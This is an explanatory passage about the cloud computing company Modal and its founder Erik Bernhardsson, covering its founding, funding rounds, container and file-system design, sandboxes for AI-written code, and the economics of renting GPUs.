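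This arrangement passes the problem of idle machines to the provider, which can work because the provider has many customers who can share them. If one team needs 100 machines in the morning and another needs 100 in the afternoon, they need 200 if each keeps its own, but only 100 if they share. Bernhardsson called this pooling a "free lunch", though the saving shrinks when customers all want machines at the same time.

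He also wanted changes to cloud infrastructure to take effect in less than a second. Engineers could then create a database for a single test and have it disappear afterwards, instead of maintaining an imitation on their own computers. And he wanted to control everything through ordinary code, such as a Python library, so that users could create ten similar resources with a loop. Configuration files start out simple, he argued, but users soon need to repeat resources or make one setting depend on another, so they add templates, then functions, and end up with an awkward new programming language.

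Bernhardsson presented the list as opinionated predictions, some of which might prove wrong, and he named no product. He later became more selective about where serverless computing was useful. In 2024 he told Latent Space that it had always felt a little like "a solution looking for a problem" and that ordinary web services didn't need it much, but data work did.

### From a solo prototype to a company

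Bernhardsson began building the system alone during the pandemic, writing code 12 hours a day after years of managing people. He decided to write his own file system and container software, which could fetch only the files a program used, so that code would start in the cloud within about a second. Most people he described this to, including investors, told him he was "nuts", and many advised him to use Kubernetes. He saw the difficulty as an advantage. He told General Catalyst that anyone can copy a product that takes two months to build, but one that seems to need five years will probably take 25, so he was looking for something that would take one or two years.

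Bubna, who became Modal's chief technology officer, had studied mathematics and computer science at MIT and was an early engineer at Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI models. In 2014 he became the first Indian student to win gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics, according to *Modal*, a profile by Gupta (2025) from the investment firm Contrary. An investor introduced him to Bernhardsson, and after a handful of conversations Bubna quit Scale and moved across the country to New York.

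Bernhardsson had written at length about careful hiring, but he chose a co-founder he had just met. He now calls this "bad process, good outcome" and says nobody should do the same.

Some sources call Bernhardsson Modal's founder and others call him its co-founder because Bubna joined later. Gupta writes that Bernhardsson founded the company alone in January 2021 and that Bubna joined as co-founder in August. Techstrong TV's *Shaping the Future of Data Team Infrastructure* calls Bernhardsson "Founder and CEO", while Zero Prime Podcast's *Overcoming Self-Doubt to Become a Founder with Erik Bernhardsson* calls him "co-founder and CEO". Both titles are defensible. The January date matches Bernhardsson's exit from Better, but he was still choosing among several ideas in April, so "2021" is a safer founding date.

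Amplify Partners, a venture capital firm, led Modal's first funding round, a seed round, when the company had a team of four. One of the firm's investors had met Bernhardsson in autumn 2019 through his work on nearest neighbour search. That work, which included Annoy, therefore helped Modal raise money, although Modal had nothing to do with vector databases. Sacra's *Modal Labs* reports that the round raised $7 million in early 2022. The amount agrees with the October 2023 press release in which Modal reported that a later $16 million investment had brought the total to $23 million. According to Gupta, the boom in startup funding during the pandemic helped Bernhardsson raise money without a solid prototype.

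Before that, he had funded Modal himself. He took no salary for a long time, and in 2022 he was "basically broke", he told General Catalyst. The market for technology companies had just collapsed. In the same account, he said Modal had "barely any revenue" around the middle of 2022, a year and a half after it started. He told Amplify Partners in 2025 that it had "zero revenue and zero customers" at that point.

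The founders had put nearly all their effort into infrastructure, and Bernhardsson admits they didn't listen to customers in the first year. But they had added GPUs about a year before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Bubna recalls they had older kinds of AI in mind, such as computer vision, and didn't expect the GPUs to be "that big of a deal".

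## How Modal works, how it grew and how Bernhardsson runs it

Modal lets a programmer run a Python function on a machine in the cloud almost as easily as on a laptop. When Bernhardsson first described the product on his blog, his example was a function that squares a number. The programmer adds a decorator, a line above the function that changes how Python treats it. About a second after the program starts, the function is running on a remote machine.

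### From a laptop to a cloud GPU

Suppose the function transcribes a recording and needs a GPU. The programmer names the type of GPU and the required software packages in the code, so there are no configuration files. When the program runs, Modal's Python library sends the function to the cloud. If Modal has no container image with those packages, it builds one in the cloud. A scheduler finds a machine with the right GPU, and the machine starts a container and runs the function. Anything the function prints appears on the programmer's laptop, and the result comes back as if the function had run locally.

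When the same program applies the function to a thousand recordings, Modal starts more containers. In February 2024, Bernhardsson told Latent Space that Modal could spread work over at least 100 GPUs in a few seconds and over thousands in a couple of minutes. Functions whose packages conflict can run in separate containers and still call one another like ordinary Python functions.

Bernhardsson had to replace much of the usual container software to make this fast. Docker, the best-known container tool, starts from an image, which holds every file the container might need. An engineer builds the image and uploads it, and the cloud machine downloads it before running anything. Most images take up several gigabytes, and Bernhardsson estimated that programs never read 99% of that data, such as the time zone information for Uzbekistan.

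Uploading a 5-gigabyte image at 100 megabits per second takes almost seven minutes. Docker can skip blocks of files that haven't changed since the last upload, but if one file changes, Docker has to send its whole block again.

Modal kept runc, the small program Docker uses to start containers, but had it use Modal's own file system. Every file appears to be in place, but the file system fetches each one over the network only when the program opens it. If the function reads 1% of the 5 gigabytes, the machine fetches only 50 megabytes.

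Images also overlap heavily because many programs use the same machine learning libraries. Modal therefore keeps files in a content-addressed store, which computes a fingerprint from each file's contents and uses it as the file's address. Identical files get the same address, so the store needs only one copy, and a machine that has already fetched a library can reuse it for the next container. Bernhardsson wrote that Modal could build a 100-gigabyte container and start 100 copies in a few seconds. Sending the full image to every copy would require moving 10 terabytes.

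Fetching files on demand helps less when a program needs most of its data. An AI model, for example, has to load its weights, the numbers it learned in training, before it can answer. By February 2024 Modal could save a snapshot of a container's ordinary memory once the program had finished setting up, then start later copies from that snapshot. Modal planned to look at GPU memory next.

Fast starts can also lower a customer's bill. Bernhardsson told Latent Space that Modal charged slightly more per GPU-hour than the large clouds, but only for the time the GPU was running. A customer who needs ten GPUs for six hours a day and two for the other 18 uses 96 GPU-hours. Keeping ten GPUs all day means paying for 240, so Modal is cheaper as long as its hourly price is less than 2.5 times as high. The advantage mostly disappears when a company trains a large model, because training keeps the GPUs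 busy around the clock. Bernhardsson admitted that Modal was relatively weak at such training and didn't yet support the very fast connections between machines that the largest runs need.

### The first customers

Modal was meant to run any kind of code, and Bernhardsson long described it as a better Kubernetes for data teams. In mid-2022, when Modal still had barely any users, the founders began looking for a specific use for it. Around that time, Stable Diffusion came out. It is a freely available model that turns text into images, and it suited Modal because a user sends a short prompt, a GPU does an enormous amount of arithmetic, and a fairly small file comes back. The model also doesn't need to store anything between requests, so Modal can start and stop containers freely.

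Bernhardsson gave General Catalyst the monthly revenue for that period:

| Month | Revenue |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | about $100 |
| October 2022 | $1,000 |
| November 2022 | $5,000 |
| January 2023 | $30,000 |

The first major customer, Mage, moved most of its traffic to Modal in early 2023. Bernhardsson set an alarm for after 1 a.m. but kept waking up every hour to check how busy the GPUs were. He said Modal went overnight from almost no revenue to $50,000 a month. That doesn't quite fit with January revenue of $30,000, unless some of it came from Mage or he was using "almost no revenue" loosely. He relaxed a little only when Modal had two or three customers of that size.

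### Funding and revenue since 2023

Modal's valuation and revenue rose slowly at first and then very fast:

| Date | Round | Valuation | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Series A, $16 million | – | – |
| September 2025 | Series B, about $88 million | $1.1 billion | about $60 million |
| May 2026 | Series C, $355 million | $4.65 billion | over $300 million |
| October 2026 | Series D, $750 million | $15.75 billion | just over $1 billion |

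Lux Capital led the Series B, bringing Modal's total funding to $111 million, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The table's figure for that round is that total minus the $23 million Modal had raised by the end of the Series A. The revenue figures for 2026 are the company's own. Modal (2026) announced the $300 million with its Series C, and Bernhardsson announced the $1 billion in *Modal crosses $1B in Annualized Run Rate and raises $750M Series D* (2026). Accel led the Series D, according to Stanciuc's *Modal raises $750M at $15.75bn valuation as run rate tops $1bn* (2026). The valuation includes the new money, according to Colliander's *Ex-Spotify-svensken* (2026) in the Swedish business paper Realtid.

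The $60 million figure is from Reuters, as reported by the business site Pulse 2.0. It is consistent with Modal's claim in May that it had grown fivefold since September, and roughly consistent with Bernhardsson's claim in October that it had grown more than 15-fold in a year. Palazzolo and Muppidi, reporters at The Information, put revenue in March 2025 at $3.3 million a month, or nearly $40 million a year. Sacra, which estimates private companies' finances, gives $90 million for June 2025, which is hard to reconcile with $60 million three months later. Its later estimates are $160 million at the end of 2025, $545 million in July 2026 and $825 million in September.

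The valuation was about 18 times annualized revenue in September 2025 and about 16 times in both 2026 rounds, so it rose because revenue grew, not because investors paid more for each dollar of revenue. Annualized revenue of $1 billion means that Modal was selling about $83 million of computing a month, and much of that goes to its suppliers. In 2024 Bernhardsson spoke of costs of 70 or 80 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate, $1 billion would leave $200–300 million to pay for everything else. Palazzolo and Muppidi noted that investors were eager to back companies like Modal despite questions about those companies' profit margins.

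Modal's customers had also become more varied. Bernhardsson's October announcement lists companies that generate video, train robots and search for new drugs. One customer, TypeSafe AI, processed a trillion tokens (the pieces of text that language models read and write) in the first three days of its product Jev, or almost four million a second.

### Sandboxes

In 2023 Modal launched sandboxes, isolated environments for running untrusted code. Customers whose products used AI to write code had asked for a safe way to run it. Ordinary containers share the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, so malicious code may be able to escape through a flaw in the kernel. Modal uses gVisor, a Google product that puts a second, smaller kernel between the code and the host's kernel.

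A programmer writes an ordinary Modal function in advance, but a running program can create a sandbox. Suppose an AI agent has to fix a bug. The agent's software opens a sandbox and copies in the customer's code. The agent then edits the code, installs packages and runs the tests. If it deletes the wrong files, it damages only the copy. When the agent finishes, the software can save the fix and delete the sandbox.

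AI companies also use sandboxes to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earns good scores. Each attempt at a coding task needs somewhere to run. According to Modal (2025), Meta ran thousands of sandboxes at once to train its Code World Models this way.

Modal engineers Colin Weld and Connor Adams later rebuilt the system to support millions of sandboxes at once and create tens of thousands per second, according to InfoQ's *Beyond Kubernetes at Modal* (2026). By October 2026, sandboxes had reached $300 million in annualized revenue, about 30% of Modal's total, according to Sacra. The whole company's annualized revenue had been about that much in May.

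### Renting GPUs instead of owning them

Modal rents its GPUs from other cloud companies. Bernhardsson wants costs to rise and fall with revenue, so that Modal pays for a GPU only when a customer is paying to use it. He also thinks a startup has better uses for its money than hardware. Pooling customers makes the rented machines go further. Here are three invented customers and the number of GPUs each needs at different times of day:

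| | Midnight–8 a.m. | 8 a.m.–4 p.m. | 4 p.m.–midnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer A | 20 | 100 | 40 |
| Customer B | 30 | 40 | 100 |
| Customer C | 90 | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 140 | 160 | 150 |

If each customer kept enough GPUs for its own peak, the customers would need 290 in total and use 52% of that capacity. If they shared, they would need only 160 and use 94%.

Suppose the provider charges $3 per GPU-hour. Buying GPUs or reserving them long-term costs it $2 an hour, whether or not anyone uses them, and renting them by the hour costs $2.30. The next table shows how much it has left each day after paying for GPUs, first with all three customers and then after Customer C leaves.

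| | Three customers | After C leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Own or reserve 160 GPUs | $3,120 | $240 |
| Rent everything by the hour | $2,520 | $1,848 |
| Reserve 140, rent the rest by the hour | $3,528 | $1,200 |

Renting hardware by the hour is safest if customers may leave, but a provider with steady demand earns more by reserving the capacity it always needs. Modal shifted towards reservations as it grew, and by February 2024 it had added "a pretty significant amount" of them, Bernhardsson told Latent Space. He called a reservation a step towards owning the hardware.

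He also argues that GPU capacity is becoming a commodity. If many companies offer the same chips, they can compete only on price, while the software on top can still set a company apart. His example is Snowflake, a database company that runs on Amazon's cloud and others but competed successfully with Amazon's own database, Redshift. In September 2026 he told General Catalyst, a friendly audience because it had co-led Modal's Series C, that he was "not a GPU hoarder", though he wouldn't rule out buying some.

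Owning hardware has advantages that Bernhardsson leaves out of his argument. An owner keeps the profit that a renter pays to its supplier, and can use its chips as security for loans. The pseudonymous writer ByteMaster compares owning with renting in *Modal привлекла $750 млн при оценке $15,75 млрд* (2026). The cloud company Lambda borrowed $1 billion at 6.78%, and Sharon AI sold debt secured on its GPUs at 9.95%. But borrowers owe interest whether or not customers come. CoreWeave, another cloud company that owns GPUs, paid $640 million in interest in the second quarter of 2026 and had a net loss of $626 million.

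The yearly cost of a GPU also depends on how long it lasts. A $30,000 chip costs $10,000 a year over three years, but $5,000 a year over six. When a Latent Space host suggested that a good technology chief might make hardware last seven years, Bernhardsson brought up Waste Management, an American rubbish company that had inflated its profits by assuming its trucks would last longer than they did.

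Because Modal rents its GPUs, the larger risk is that it may not find any available. It used three large clouds in early 2024. It had five suppliers in 2025 and 13 by May 2026, according to Pulse 2.0, and ByteMaster counts more than 20 in October. Using so many suppliers makes it easier to find spare GPUs, but it also shows that Modal has had to search hard for them.

Large customers might also leave to rent GPUs directly. Bernhardsson said this risk "keeps me up at night" and mentioned Heroku, an earlier cloud service that lost customers once they grew big enough to run their own systems on Amazon's cloud. He believes Modal can keep its large customers because it wastes less GPU time than they would, but that advantage is smallest for customers whose demand is steady.

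### Two forecasts from 2024

In the February 2024 interview, Bernhardsson predicted that GPU prices "have to drop eventually". He compared spending on GPUs to the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, when investors lost money but consumers benefited from the cables for decades. There was still no glut of computing power in May 2026, when Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* (2026) described its scarcity as a threat to AI companies' growth. Scarcity usually keeps prices up, but he gave no date, so this doesn't prove him wrong. A fair test would also have to account for better chips, since a new GPU that costs twice as much per hour but does four times the work halves the price of computing.

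He also expected AI to increase demand for engineers. In his view, AI makes software cheaper to build, so people will want more of it, as they have over the past few decades. He thought the world could use ten times as many developers. He was still predicting a tenfold increase in October 2025, according to the description of The Peel's *Building AI-Native Infrastructure for Developers* (2025).

This depends on how much more software people want. If AI makes each engineer five times as productive, companies will need more engineers only if they build more than five times as much software. The growth of Modal's sandboxes suggests that AI is producing a lot of code, which supports the first half of his argument. It is weak evidence for the second half, because agents can write and test that code with little human work. As agents get better at whole projects, past increases in productivity become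 a less useful guide to demand for engineers, because earlier tools still needed an engineer to use them.

### Bernhardsson as chief executive

Bernhardsson was still Modal's chief executive on 27 October 2026, when the New York Stock Exchange listed him as a guest on its live programme, according to EconoTimes' *NYSE Names Modal CEO for Live Discussion After $750 Million Round* (2026). Modal had more than 120 employees in New York, San Francisco and Stockholm at the time of the Series C, Converge Digest reported.

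Bernhardsson said in 2024 that, because of his experience at Better.com, managing a large staff was something he didn't "feel nervous about at all". Selling to big companies was less familiar, because both Spotify and Better sold to consumers. At Spotify he learned to hire smart people and give them a lot of freedom. When Modal had seven people, they had five gold medals from the International Olympiad in Informatics between them, which Bernhardsson called "a fairly irrelevant metric". But he thinks competitive programmers suit Modal, where engineers have to work out how to fit containers onto machines and which machines to rent. Modal's software chooses which machines to rent by continuously solving a mathematical optimization problem.

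Bernhardsson lets customers' behaviour guide the product. Modal released sandboxes, watched what people built with them and developed the uses that became popular. He told Latent Space that sandboxes should stop a model from installing malicious software or stealing secrets. Neither that interview nor the one with General Catalyst covers regulation or broader AI risks.

Agents are now among the users Modal has to design for. Latent Space introduced its July 2026 interview with Modal's co-founder Akshat Bubna by arguing that the cloud was built for developers and that agents are changing that. Bernhardsson, however, told General Catalyst that models learn from what humans have written, so a tool that is good for developers is probably good for agents too. Both need clear error messages, descriptive names and fast feedback. The main difference he sees is that agents cope worse when a tool's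 commands change, so Modal has to keep its commands more stable. In 2024 he said Modal was still changing its syntax "quite a lot".
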